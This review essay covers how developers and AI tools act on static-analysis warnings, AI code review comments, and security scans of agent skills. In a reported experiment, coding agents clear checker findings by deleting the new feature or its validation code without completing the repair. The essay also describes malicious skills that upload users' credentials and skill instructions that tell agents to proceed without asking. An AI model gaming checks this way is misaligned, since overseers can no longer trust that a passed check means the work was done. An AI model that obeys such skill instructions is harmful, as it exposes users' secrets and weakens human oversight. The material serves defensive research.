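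In *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025), Kószó, Aladics and colleagues collected about 1.2 million warnings from 102 Java projects, mainly with a linter called PMD. They classified 16% of the warnings as actionable, which is not the same as the share that developers fixed.

The first problem is that Kószó and colleagues ran the tools themselves and did not check whether the projects' developers used PMD or SpotBugs, the other tool. Many developers may therefore never have seen the warnings they are counted as ignoring. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that a warning nobody addresses is non-actionable in practice, whatever the reason. That may be a fair definition for training software to predict which warnings will disappear, but it is of little use for studying alert fatigue, because people can't get tired of warnings they don't receive.

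The second problem is that they dropped exact duplicates among the non-actionable warnings but not among the actionable ones, which raises the actionable share. The results for individual projects also look odd. Spring Framework has 2,489 actionable warnings and no others, while RuneLite has 969 actionable and 112,441 non-actionable ones. It is hard to believe that Spring's developers fixed everything PMD could find, or that the two teams differ that much.

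The collection is more useful for comparing rules. Of PMD's 283 rules, 231 (82%) produced both warnings that disappeared and warnings that remained. Whether a warning disappears evidently depends a good deal on the surrounding code, which developers ignore when they dismiss warnings by type.

A third problem for all research of this kind is that a warning can disappear without anyone having fixed it. *A Longitudinal Study of Static Analysis Warning Evolution* (2019), which followed warnings in Apache's open-source projects, notes that developers remove warnings gradually as they add or change code. A developer who rewrites a function for some other reason may remove several warnings by accident.

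Xue, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Actionable Warning Is Not Enough*, found that warnings often disappear without a real bug being fixed. From 500 popular C projects, they collected 1,889 warnings that had disappeared and 39,052 that had not. Of the disappeared warnings they checked by hand, only 19.5% had pointed to real bugs. In one example, Infer warned that a program might use a missing value, although the code already checked for that. The warning vanished when a developer reorganised the data structure for an unrelated reason. If the 19.5% held for all 1,889, about 370 of the roughly 41,000 warnings (less than 1%) would have led to the removal of a real bug.

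Even so, the other 39,052 warnings aren't necessarily false. Xue and colleagues labelled a warning a false alarm if it stayed in the code for more than two years. But it may have stayed because nobody saw it, because the bug was real but harmless, like many of the FindBugs warnings at Google, or because fixing it would have been too much work.

Xue and colleagues also showed that these labels can miss real bugs. They trained a model to rank warnings by how likely they were to be real bugs, ran it on 2,197 warnings from six projects, and sent the top ten from each project to its developers. The developers confirmed 27 of the 60 as real bugs. All 27 were still in the code, and the usual method would eventually have counted each as a false alarm if nobody had reported it. The developers did respond once someone had selected a few warnings and sent them directly.

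Wienczkowski gives a more encouraging figure for security warnings, but its source is unclear. Developers in 30 open-source Java projects reportedly never addressed 56% of them, which would mean they addressed 44%. Wienczkowski credits a 2019 paper by Aloraini, Nagappan and colleagues, *An empirical study of security warnings from static application security testing tools*, but that study examined C++ projects. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) also lists earlier work on how security warnings persist in C++ projects, not Java ones. The 56% may come from different research or be a mistake, so it is safer not to rely on it until someone traces it.

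### Using language models to remove false positives

If developers lack the time to sort warnings, a language model might do it for them. The model checks each warning against the relevant code, and developers see only the warnings it classifies as real problems. It can mistakenly keep a false alarm or dismiss a real problem. Dismissing a real problem is worse because nobody is likely to notice the mistake.

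*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java test programs, to test several filters that remove false alarms from static analysis results. About half the programs contain a deliberate vulnerability, and the rest look suspicious but are safe. Four static analysis tools together flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 safe programs. The best filter combined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent, a framework that lets a model search and read code over many steps. This filter left false alarms on 6.3% of the safe programs.

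Xiong and Zhang then ran the same filter on the vulnerable programs. It dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities (22%), or roughly one for every four false alarms it removed. A team that measured only precision would have missed this loss, because filtering would have raised precision from 52% to about 93% if the four tools had flagged all the vulnerable programs.

The filter missed far more flaws of some types than others. It missed about 1% of SQL injection flaws, where an attacker can slip commands into a database query, but 77% of cases of weak encryption and 85% of cases of weak hashing, a related weakness in how programs scramble data. For SQL injection, the model can trace an attacker's input through the code to the place where it does harm. Weak encryption involves no such path, so the model has to identify which algorithms are weak and assess whether that matters, and it sometimes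 dismissed a finding as only a matter of best practice.

This is a bad sign for using a model to filter an AI safety linter's findings. An overly broad permission or a server package with no fixed version is more like weak encryption than SQL injection, because the finding is about what could go wrong later. A model might well dismiss `Bash(python:*)` as untidy but harmless. Xiong and Zhang did not test agent settings, so this comparison is only an analogy.

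Tests on real projects gave better results, but the samples were small. The next table combines Xiong and Zhang's tests with those in *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025). OpenHands is another framework for reading code in steps. The counts for the real projects are calculated from the published percentages.

| Test | Model | False alarms removed | Real findings lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
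| Xiong and Zhang, benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent | about 1,220 of 1,303 | 314 of 1,411 |
| Xiong and Zhang, Java projects | GPT-5 with OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Xiong and Zhang, Java projects | Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| Xiong and Zhang, Java projects | DeepSeek Chat with OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
| Xiong and Zhang, C and C++ projects | Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent | 21 of 22 | 1 of 28 |
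| Iranmanesh and colleagues, Java projects | GPT-5 | 32 of 35 | 0 of 23 |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues, Java projects | gpt-oss-20b | 33 of 35 | 5 of 23 |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues, Java projects | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 35 | 0 of 23 |

GPT-5 lost two-thirds of the real findings in one test and none in another. The instructions may explain part of the gap. Iranmanesh and colleagues gave the model the path data takes through the program and rules for each type of vulnerability. When they gave GPT-5 only the warning and some nearby code, its overall score on the same projects was much lower.

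Iranmanesh and colleagues' sample was also easier to filter than it looks. Of the 35 false alarms, 29 came from two projects that had no real vulnerabilities in the sample, so dismissing every warning from those two projects would have removed 83% of the false alarms without losing any real vulnerabilities. They also labelled warnings by comparing them with the published fix for a known vulnerability, so a warning about some other real flaw would have counted as false.

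Xiong and Zhang's test on C and C++ projects is more convincing in some ways. Developers had fixed the vulnerabilities months after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the fixes, and two people labelled each of the 50 warnings independently. Claude Sonnet 4 removed 21 of 22 false alarms when it could search the project, but only eight when it had to answer at once, even if it received all the files that the searching version had opened. The filter also lost one of the 28 real findings. Those findings included accurate warnings about minor matters such as unused code, so the loss rate for serious vulnerabilities could be higher than 4%.

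Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and newer models may well miss fewer real problems. The tests measured how well the models' answers matched labels, not whether developers who receive a shorter list fix more of it. If developers would otherwise ignore the whole list, a filter that misses a fifth of the real problems could still leave the software safer. Xiong and Zhang recommend using such filters to support a person's decision and advise against letting them suppress warnings automatically.

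Sajadi and colleagues tried to prevent false alarms by correcting the tool's rules. They ran CodeQL, a widely used security analyser, on vulnerable versions of 110 Java projects and reviewed 500 false positives by hand. In 37% of cases, CodeQL had overlooked a check or safeguard in the code. In another 29%, the code ran somewhere harmless, such as in a test. These cases are similar to an agent that has broad permissions but runs in a disposable container.

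Sajadi and colleagues rewrote the rules to recognise these situations. The new rules removed 409 of the 500 false positives (82%), but only 16% of all the reported paths and locations in the wider dataset, because many of the corrections depended on the details of one project. They also missed one of the eight known vulnerabilities that the original rules had found. The researchers then asked two AI coding agents to adapt the rules to individual projects. The agents succeeded in 56% and 62% of tasks when they had the researchers' corrections, and in 28% when they started from scratch. A corrected rule stays in the project, where developers can read it, test it and reverse it if it hides too much, unlike a filter's decision about a single warning.

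## AI code reviewers: how many of their comments lead to a change

Language models also review code and comment on what they find. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a developer proposes a change as a pull request, and people or AI tools comment on it before it enters the project. Each comment starts a thread, which people can reply to and mark as resolved. Estimates of the share of AI comments that developers act on range from 0.9% for one tool to 90% in one company project, in large part because researchers count different things.

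### Threads marked as resolved

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies to use thread status. It covers 54,713 comments that three AI reviewers (GitHub's Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex) left in 341 Python projects. A comment counted as resolved if its thread was marked resolved on GitHub. The resolution rate was 72.9% for Copilot (33,265 of 45,668), 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex.

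The paper's abstract gives the 72.9% as Copilot's share of all resolved comments, but that share is about 85%. The paper also mistakenly gives December 2023 as the cut-off for pull requests, though some of its examples come from 2025. The researchers collected the data in early 2026.

The three tools comment on different things, so Copilot's higher rate doesn't show that it is the better reviewer. About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, where code is missing or does the wrong thing. Copilot commented much more on documentation and on other ways to write the same code. Across all three tools, developers accepted about 74% of comments on maintainability and 67% of those on how the code works.

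Developers replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments, so nobody knows why they left most of them open. Cynthia and colleagues sorted 470 of the discussions by what the developers wrote.

| What happened in the unresolved thread | Discussions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer accepted the advice but left the thread open | 114 | 24% |
| The code was written that way on purpose | 112 | 24% |
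| The comment was incorrect | 67 | 14% |
| The developer disagreed with the comment or questioned it | 39 | 8% |
| The issue needed more discussion | 36 | 8% |
| The developer passed the work to an agent or a colleague | 31 | 7% |
| The developer put the change off | 25 | 5% |
| The developer accepted the drawback as a trade-off | 19 | 4% |
| The code already dealt with the problem | 12 | 3% |
| The developer dismissed the comment as worthless | 11 | 2% |
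| Other | 4 | 1% |

A quarter of these "unresolved" comments had therefore succeeded. In 79 cases (17%), the comment was plainly wrong, including those where the code already handled the problem. Adding 37 of the "on purpose" cases, in which the reviewer had flagged correct, intended behaviour, would bring the total to 116. Reviewers often lacked information that only the project's developers had.

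Developers accepted 75.5% of comments that included replacement code, which they can apply directly on GitHub, and 64.6% of comments without it. This comparison excludes threads closed by AI agents and includes comments that a developer said they had fixed. Replacement code was the strongest predictor of acceptance the researchers found, while clarity and length made little difference. But their statistical model predicted acceptance only slightly better than chance, and reviewers may offer replacement code mainly when the problem is simple. The result fits Google's preference for checks that come with a fix, but it doesn't prove that the fix persuades developers.

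### Edits, labels and replies

A stricter test is whether the code later changed in the way the comment asked. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 4,486 comments from four AI review tools in 51 projects, and to 1,166 comments by human reviewers in the same projects over the same periods. The researchers used one language model to classify whether each comment made a specific suggestion, and another to classify whether later edits addressed it. The models distinguished addressed comments from the rest with about 92% accuracy on a sample of 150 comments that people had also labelled.

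Developers addressed between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool, and 60% of those from human reviewers. The tools were weak by current standards, since they ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and 40% of the comments from the most widely used one contained no specific suggestion. The tool that reached 19.2% attached its comments to particular lines, and its prompt included an instruction to avoid generalities.

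Less experienced authors addressed a larger share of the AI comments that made a specific suggestion. Authors with at most 124 earlier commits (saved sets of changes) in the project addressed 16% of them, compared with 3.3% for authors with more than 1,013. The relative gap was much smaller for human comments, of which the two groups addressed roughly 80% and 61%, although the second figure is based on only 28 comments.

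Experienced contributors may need the advice less, or may know why the code looks as it does. Too many poor comments may also have caused alert fatigue. Sun and colleagues' data can't separate these explanations. Developers acted more often on reviews they had asked for, which hints at fatigue. With the most widely used tool, they addressed 12.8% of specific suggestions from requested reviews and 6.8% of those from automatic ones, but only 86 suggestions came from requested reviews.

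Cynthia and colleagues found that a project's core developers closed 78% of the Copilot threads that pull request authors closed themselves. This is compatible with the gap because core developers may also have received most of the comments.

In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) studied three software projects at the appliance maker Beko, where a GPT-4 tool commented on pull requests and developers had to label each comment before closing their request. Developers labeled 73.8% of 1,408 comments "Resolved", which was supposed to mean that they had made the change. The share was 55% in one project and 90% in another.

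When a label is compulsory, people may pick whichever is quickest, and Cihan and colleagues warn that some developers may have chosen "Resolved" without changing anything. About 1,040 comments were labelled "Resolved", yet the researchers counted only 157 commits made after comments from the tool or a human reviewer. One commit can address several comments, and the two counts may not cover the same pull requests, but the difference is large enough to take the warning seriously. Pull requests also stayed open longer after the tool was introduced, averaging 8 hours 20 minutes, up from 5 hours 52 minutes, although in one project the time fell by half.

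Acceptance looks lower when judged by developers' replies. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) collected 332,693 comments by CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer, and analysed the 31,073 that had received a reply. Developers accepted 36.4% of these and rejected 56.3%, and the rest led to discussion. Many rejected comments were wrong, redundant or outside the scope of the change. But developers who agree with a comment can fix the code without replying. The acceptance rate for all comments would be 3.4% if developers acted on none of the unanswered ones, and 94% if they acted on all of them.

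| Study | Comments counted | What counted as success | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cynthia and colleagues | All comments by three reviewers | The thread was marked as resolved | 55–73%, by tool |
| Cihan and colleagues | Comments with a compulsory label | The author chose "Resolved" | 74% |
| Lin and colleagues | Comments with a reply | The reply accepted the comment | 36% |
| Sun and colleagues | All comments by four tools, on merged pull requests | A later edit dealt with the comment | 0.9–19%, by tool |

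Differences in measurement probably explain much of the spread, but the tools and projects differ too, so the exact share is unknown. It seems likely that people closed many Copilot threads without changing the code. Otherwise, the figures would mean that developers act on Copilot's comments (73%) more often than the developers in Sun and colleagues' study acted on comments from their own colleagues (60%).

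Later edits are an imperfect measure of whether developers acted on a comment. Google used them to estimate how often developers resolved its AI-written comments, because only about 10% of the comments in code review received explicit feedback. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices* cautions that an unrelated edit can make a comment look resolved. Merge rates are an even less direct measure. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that pull requests reviewed only by AI merged 45% of the time, compared with 68% for those reviewed only by people. The paper attributes the gap to noisy AI comments, but maintainers may instead have not bothered to review pull requests they didn't want.

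Newer data may be better. GitHub rebuilt Copilot's reviewer in March 2026, promising less noise (*Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture*, 2026). Since August, people who close a Copilot comment can mark it "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" (GitHub, 2026). Those labels would separate fixes from dismissals if people chose them more carefully than some of Beko's developers may have.

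### A closed thread with the fault still there

A comment marked "Addressed" in good faith may still be marked wrongly. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, argues that applying a suggested edit, closing a thread and repairing the fault can each happen without the others. A developer can apply an edit that doesn't work, or close a thread without editing anything. A fault can also disappear because somebody rewrote the code for another reason.

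Alenezi's example is a function that reads a quantity, such as the number of items in an order. The function should reject zero and negative numbers, but a reviewer comments that it accepts −3. The code then goes through four more versions.

| Version | What the developer did | Is −3 rejected? | Is 0 rejected? | Is the fault gone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Wrote the original code | No | No | No |
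| 1 | Reformatted the line | No | No | No |
| 2 | Added a check for negative numbers | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Moved the check into a helper function and corrected it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Changed the helper function | Yes | No | No |

Suppose the developer tests version 2 with the reviewer's example, sees that the function now rejects −3, and closes the thread. The developer made the edit in good faith, but customers can still order zero items. Closing the thread at version 3 would have been correct until version 4 brought the fault back. The thread would have stayed closed because nobody had changed the function that the reviewer commented on.

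Alenezi also tested ways of tracking faults on 441 artificial cases built from small Python programs. One method assumed that a fault was fixed once the commented lines had changed, and it was wrong in 73% of the versions that still contained the fault. Rerunning only the reviewer's example after relevant changes reduced this to 37%, and rerunning three well-chosen tests reduced it to 11%. Alenezi designed the cases to produce these mistakes, so the percentages don't estimate how often they happen in real projects, but they do show that a single passing example is weak evidence of a repair.

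A linter has an advantage here because it can apply the same rule after every change. If a developer removes `Bash(python:*)` from an agent's settings and a colleague restores it a month later, a linter that still runs will report the setting again, while a closed review thread will not reopen. The linter's weakness, as in version 2, is that a developer can satisfy the rule without removing the danger, which is the problem with the `devbox` permission.

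Software has also begun to judge whether review comments have been addressed. Alenezi notes that GitHub introduced automatic resolution of Copilot's comments in September 2026 and has not published how it decides which comments to resolve. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators have been able to let Copilot approve pull requests since the same month, though the option is off by default. Copilot also reviews pull requests written by its own coding agent. AI systems could therefore write a change, find a fault in it and decide that the fault has been fixed.

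### When an agent receives the finding

Developers often leave findings unfixed because they are busy or the fix is tedious. An agent could handle these findings instead, since neither reason applies to it. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that judges whether each static analysis warning is correct, then fixes the code or suppresses the warning. Its instructions favour suppressing warnings on a single line, to avoid hiding later ones.

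Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested how well agents repair what a checker reports. The study used 25 pull requests with 31 planted defects, on copies of ten open-source projects. Most of the defects broke a rule of the project that is hard to infer from the code. For example, code that handles stored data might import part of the website, or a new command might lack the test that the project requires. Three of Anthropic's models worked on each pull request five times in Claude Code, with no person involved:

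- In the first setup, the agent had to review the change and fix any problems without help.
- In the second, it received findings from a commercial checker called CodeAssure. Each finding gave the location of the violation and the goal of the repair, but no replacement code. The agent got another attempt if findings remained.
- The third setup added a deletion check, which reported when the agent had removed a file that the pull request was meant to add.

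Wynter counted a run as repaired only if the defects were gone, the code passed a build check and the new feature was still there. The table gives the number of runs out of 125.

| Outcome and setup | Haiku 4.5 (small) | Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | Fable 5.1 (large) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repaired, no findings | 32 | 57 | 56 |
| Repaired, with findings | 67 | 87 | 106 |
| Repaired, with findings and deletion check | 86 | 113 | 116 |
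| Feature removed, no findings | 13 | 31 | 44 |
| Feature removed, with findings | 19 | 29 | 17 |
| Feature removed, with findings and deletion check | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Without findings, Fable 5.1 repaired the code in 56 runs and removed the defect along with the feature in another 44, usually by deleting the new file. Counting every run in which the defect was gone would give a success rate of 80%, but the model repaired the code in only 45% of runs. A fix rate like Facebook's, which is based on reports that disappear, would be misleading in the same way if agents were doing the fixing.

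Giving agents the checker's findings did not reliably stop them from deleting the feature. Sonnet 5.5 removed it about as often with findings as without them, and Haiku 4.5 removed it more often with them. Removals became rare only when the checker also flagged deleted files. Even then, agents could pass both checks without completing the task. In 21 runs across the study, an agent kept the file but deleted its new data validation code because that code depended on a forbidden import.

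The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, also relied too much on the checker. One pull request had broken four calls to the same function, and CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku 4.5 fixed only the reported call, a mistake a person might also make. Without any findings, it had fixed all four calls every time.

These agents showed no sign of alert fatigue and, if anything, were too willing to act. Wynter also gave Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5 Copilot's review comments on the five pull requests that had no planted defect, and each model edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. Copilot's comments may not have been the cause, because the models often edited correct code when working alone too. When CodeAssure reported nothing, the agents changed nothing, but in that setup they had been told only to fix its findings. An agent can easily turn a false positive that a developer would have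 ignored into an unnecessary change.

Wynter is affiliated with the company that sells CodeAssure, and CodeAssure already had the rules that the planted defects broke. It detected all 31 defects, while nine free tools without those rules together detected eight. The repair rates are therefore close to a best case. Copilot's reviews, which also lacked the project's specific rules, did not significantly change how often the agents repaired the code. Fable 5.1 made its 44 removals without CodeAssure, so they are harder to attribute to the product, but Wynter's team also wrote the program that scored the runs.

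An agent given a safety linter's finding about `Bash(python:*)` could replace the rule with the few commands the project needs. It could also delete the whole settings file, including any rules that block dangerous commands. Both would clear the warning, but deleting the file could leave the project less safe than before. A linter that sends its findings to agents should therefore check what else changed. In Wynter's experiment, the agents could not edit the files that held the projects' rules. But fixing a finding about agent settings may require editing the file that limits what the agent can do, so a person should probably approve that edit.

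## Scanners for agent skills: many flags and little agreement

The developers in the earlier cases could change the flagged code, but a skill marketplace shows its findings mainly to people deciding whether to install someone else's skill. An agent that loads a skill follows its instructions, and may run its scripts, with the user's access to files, passwords and the internet.

In February 2026, researchers uncovered a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which attackers had placed hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Scanners now flag a large share of the skills on some marketplaces. Most of the flagged skills are probably harmless, and hardly anyone has measured what people do about the flags.

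### How marketplaces scan

Marketplaces scan skills in three main ways. Pattern rules search a skill's files for text that often accompanies an attack, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. Antivirus reputation services check the files against known malware. The best known, VirusTotal, collects results from about seventy antivirus engines. Language models are used to check the instructions for whether the skill does what it claims to do and whether it requests too much access. SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner, combines a language model with pattern rules.

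ClawHub uses all three, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Another language model, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then weighs the results together with information about the skill's origin and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. Skills.sh, another marketplace, shows audits by three outside companies. Some marketplaces run no scanner, including SkillsMP, which indexes over four million skill files, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

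Adding a language model can raise or lower the number of false alarms, depending on what the model is allowed to do. In Cisco's Skill Scanner, the model can add findings or make them more severe, but it can't remove any. Yang and colleagues found that adding a model raised the share of benign skills this scanner blocked from 12% to 17–18%. SkillSpector's model can also discard findings it can't confirm. The share of benign skills SkillSpector blocked fell from 17% to 7% with one model and rose to 22% with another.

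### Why an honest skill can look like theft

One of the scanners that Yang and colleagues tested blocked ClawCall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user. ClawCall reads a secret key from the user's computer and sends it to the ClawCall service, which issued the key and uses it to recognise the customer. Most online services work this way. A skill designed to steal keys also reads a key and sends it over the internet, but to the thief, so a rule that looks for both steps in one skill matches either case.

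Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings that had led scanners to block benign skills. About 36% concerned access to credentials or local data, and nearly half of those flagged ordinary interactions with a service.

To tell the two cases apart, a scanner has to determine who owns the destination, which the files may not show. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a malicious skill that offered to prepare a project for release. It gathered every file likely to hold a password or key and uploaded them to "team shared storage".

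Other false alarms come from crude matching. Cisco's scanner reported that one skill used the shell without declaring it, although the skill listed `Bash(python3:*)`. The rule accepted only the exact word "Bash". The scanner also failed to flag that the listed permission is very broad, almost the same as the one in the running example.

Scanners also flag safety instructions. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) tested how well scanners detect instructions that loosen human oversight, such as telling an agent to go ahead without asking. Between 23% and 29% of the scanners' flags fell on instructions that tightened oversight, except for Cisco's scanner with a language model, where the share was 13%. A publisher who adds "ask the user before deleting anything" could therefore get a new warning.

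The same scanners missed most of the instructions that loosened oversight. With GPT-5.4 enabled, Cisco's scanner caught 15% of them and SkillSpector caught 46%. GPT-5.4 did better when the researchers asked it directly about oversight instead of whether the skill was malicious. It scored 0.65 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.36 for the best scanner.

### Checking a skill against its project

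Many skills are part of a larger project on GitHub, and behaviour that looks odd in isolation can make sense within that project. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, used this context to check scanners' flags. They collected 238,180 different skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. The marketplaces' own scans had flagged 6.0% of skills on SkillsDirectory, 23% on Skills.sh and 46.8% on ClawHub.

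The check had four steps:

1. The researchers took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analyser rated as high-risk, and paired each with the GitHub repository that contained it. This gave 8,153 pairs.
2. They left out ClawHub skills, which have no surrounding repository, and skills that sat at the top level of a repository. They drew 3,000 of the remaining pairs at random and managed to download the repositories for 2,887.
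3. A language model read up to 200 lines of the skill's instructions and the project's description, plus up to three other files of 100 lines each. It judged whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious.
4. The researchers combined this with a score for the project's age, activity and popularity.

Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious.

The 0.52% figure can't be used to correct ClawHub's 46.8%, because the check included no ClawHub skills. The definition of "suspicious" is a bigger problem. In the 15 remaining cases, the skill fitted its project and the project itself looked suspicious. A malicious skill slipped into an honest project would not have counted. Such cases were possible, because in about 28% of the pairs the skill and project matched only weakly in subject.

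Two researchers also reviewed 20 of the repositories by hand and judged 18 benign; the other two had disappeared. That is reassuring, but if one repository in ten were malicious, a random sample of 18 would still contain none about 15% of the time.

A benign-looking repository doesn't prove that a skill is safe. An attacker can write a convincing project description and hide the harmful code in a file that the model doesn't read, or take over a project that already looks trustworthy. Holzbauer and colleagues found that a stranger could have registered the old addresses of seven abandoned repositories. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory still linked to those addresses for 121 skills, one of which had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the account names to keep attackers out.

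Even so, the check costs about one cent per skill and provides what a scanner lacks in cases like ClawCall. Holzbauer and colleagues describe the score as an aid to triage, which seems right. It can help a person decide which flags to look at first, but it shouldn't clear a skill automatically.

### One skill, several verdicts

Scanners also disagree about which skills to flag. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on the 67,453 skills that ClawHub offered on 31 May 2026. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them (53%). Of these, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total.

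The table's last two columns give the share of skills with each ClawHub verdict that the scanner had flagged.

| Scanner | What it inspects | Skills flagged | Of 25,504 "suspicious" skills | Of 206 "malicious" skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern rules | Dangerous commands, exposed passwords | 4,434 (6.6%) | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| VirusTotal | Known malware and bad web addresses | 5,225 (7.7%) | 12.7% | 72.8% |
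| SkillSpector | Instructions and requested powers | 32,856 (48.7%) | 75.3% | 6.8% |

Much of the 81.9% is due to SkillSpector flagging over six times as many skills as either of the other scanners, so most of its flags could not have had a match. Even with the greatest possible overlap, about 71% of flagged skills would have been flagged by only one scanner. But the scanners also didn't agree much where they could have. SkillSpector flagged 63% of the skills VirusTotal flagged, compared with 49% of all skills.

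Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners look for different things. A program that steals passwords can come with innocent instructions, and a skill with no malware can still give an agent far too much power. OpenClaw likewise writes that "each scanner has a different risk surface". The table fits this explanation, since VirusTotal flagged most of the "malicious" skills and SkillSpector most of the "suspicious" ones.

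The study comes from employees of OpenClaw, which runs the marketplace, and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. The verdicts came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, and the published data include no human labels. The study can show that the scanners disagree, but not how much of the disagreement comes from their mistakes.

The amount of disagreement also varies between studies. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) looked at ClawHub's software-engineering skills on 26 June. VirusTotal and SkillSpector both flagged 19.6% of them, VirusTotal alone flagged 11.4%, and SkillSpector alone flagged 17.3%. The two scanners therefore agreed on about 41% of the skills that either had flagged, compared with 9% in Koc and colleagues' data. Software-engineering skills may differ from other skills, or the scanners may have changed in the four weeks between the two datasets. VirusTotal flagged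 36% of the ClawHub skills that Holzbauer and colleagues had results for, but only 8% in Koc and colleagues' data, so any single figure for the share of dangerous skills on a marketplace is suspect.

Koc and colleagues say that a SkillSpector finding is advice about risk, not an accusation. One skill copies meeting notes to the user's computer using the user's existing login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawHub judged it clean because it is open about what it does. SkillSpector's own recommendations are blunter, and it recommended "DO_NOT_INSTALL" for 45.8% of the 84,560 ClawHub skills whose reports Yang and colleagues collected. People who see that advice on nearly half of the skills they consider installing will probably learn to ignore it, as the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment did with alarms that were usually false.

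### Tests on skills with known labels

Researchers test which scanners are right by running them on skills already labelled malicious or benign. Yang and colleagues used 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) used 80 malicious and 60 benign ones.

| Test | Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
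| Yang and colleagues | ClawHub's pattern rules | 66 of 886 (7%) | 0 of 591 |
| Yang and colleagues | Cisco, rules only | 320 of 886 (36%) | 71 of 591 (12%) |
| Yang and colleagues | Cisco with GPT-5.4 | 781 of 886 (88%) | 98 of 591 (17%) |
| Yang and colleagues | SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 835 of 886 (94%) | 131 of 591 (22%) |
| Yang and colleagues | skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 822 of 884 (93%) | 37 of 589 (6%) |
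| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco, rules only | 73 of 80 (91%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco with Qwen3:8B | 68 of 80 (85%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

With only its rules switched on, Cisco's scanner flagged 12% of benign skills in one test and 55% in the other. Much of the gap probably comes from the tests' different cutoffs. Yang and colleagues counted a skill as blocked only if it had a finding rated high or critical, while for Truong-Le and colleagues one alert of any severity was enough.

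Adding a language model raised the number of benign skills flagged from 33 to 40 in the smaller test. The model was Qwen3:8B, which is small, so this is weak evidence against language models in general. Truong-Le and colleagues also changed the criterion for counting a skill as flagged, using the scanner's own safe-or-unsafe verdict when the model was on. Two-thirds of the benign skills in their full collection came from a public list whose entries they had not checked, so a few of the flags may have been correct.

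Skill-vetter, a skill that guides an agent through a review, has the best result in the table, but no marketplace in Yang and colleagues' survey used it. If 0.3% of a marketplace's skills were malicious, about the share that ClawHub labels malicious, roughly 96% of the skills that even skill-vetter blocked would be benign.

Attacks found on live marketplaces can also be harder to catch than those in test sets. In a sample that Etteib and colleagues reviewed by hand, SkillSpector caught 13 of 65 malicious skills and Cisco's scanner caught 10. The sample probably favours attacks hidden in written instructions, which the researchers' own detector was built to find.

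Some scanners detect an attack but don't report it. Yang and colleagues traced the causes of 412 misses by AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner made by the Chinese technology company Tencent and also used by ClawHub. In 324 of them, the language model had identified the threat but classified it as harmless or outside its task. The filters that Xiong and Zhang tested on ordinary code sometimes discarded real flaws in a similar way.

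People find these judgements hard too. In the study by Etteib and colleagues, two authors with experience in computer security reviewed 359 flagged skills in full. They classed 131 as malicious, 80 as offensive security tools or other dual-use software, and 27 as false alarms. The remaining 121, about a third, stayed in dispute. Someone with less training who sees only a summary on an installation page is unlikely to do better.

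### Who acts on a flag

The marketplace can remove a flagged skill, the publisher can change it, or the user can decide not to install it. The security company Snyk recommends in its *Technical Report* (2026) that marketplaces hold back any skill with a critical finding until a person has reviewed it. ClawHub has a process for taking down skills with a malicious verdict, but only 206 skills had that verdict in May. Koc and colleagues describe the suspicious verdict, which 25,504 skills had, as a reason to review a skill before trusting it, and much of that reviewing falls to users.

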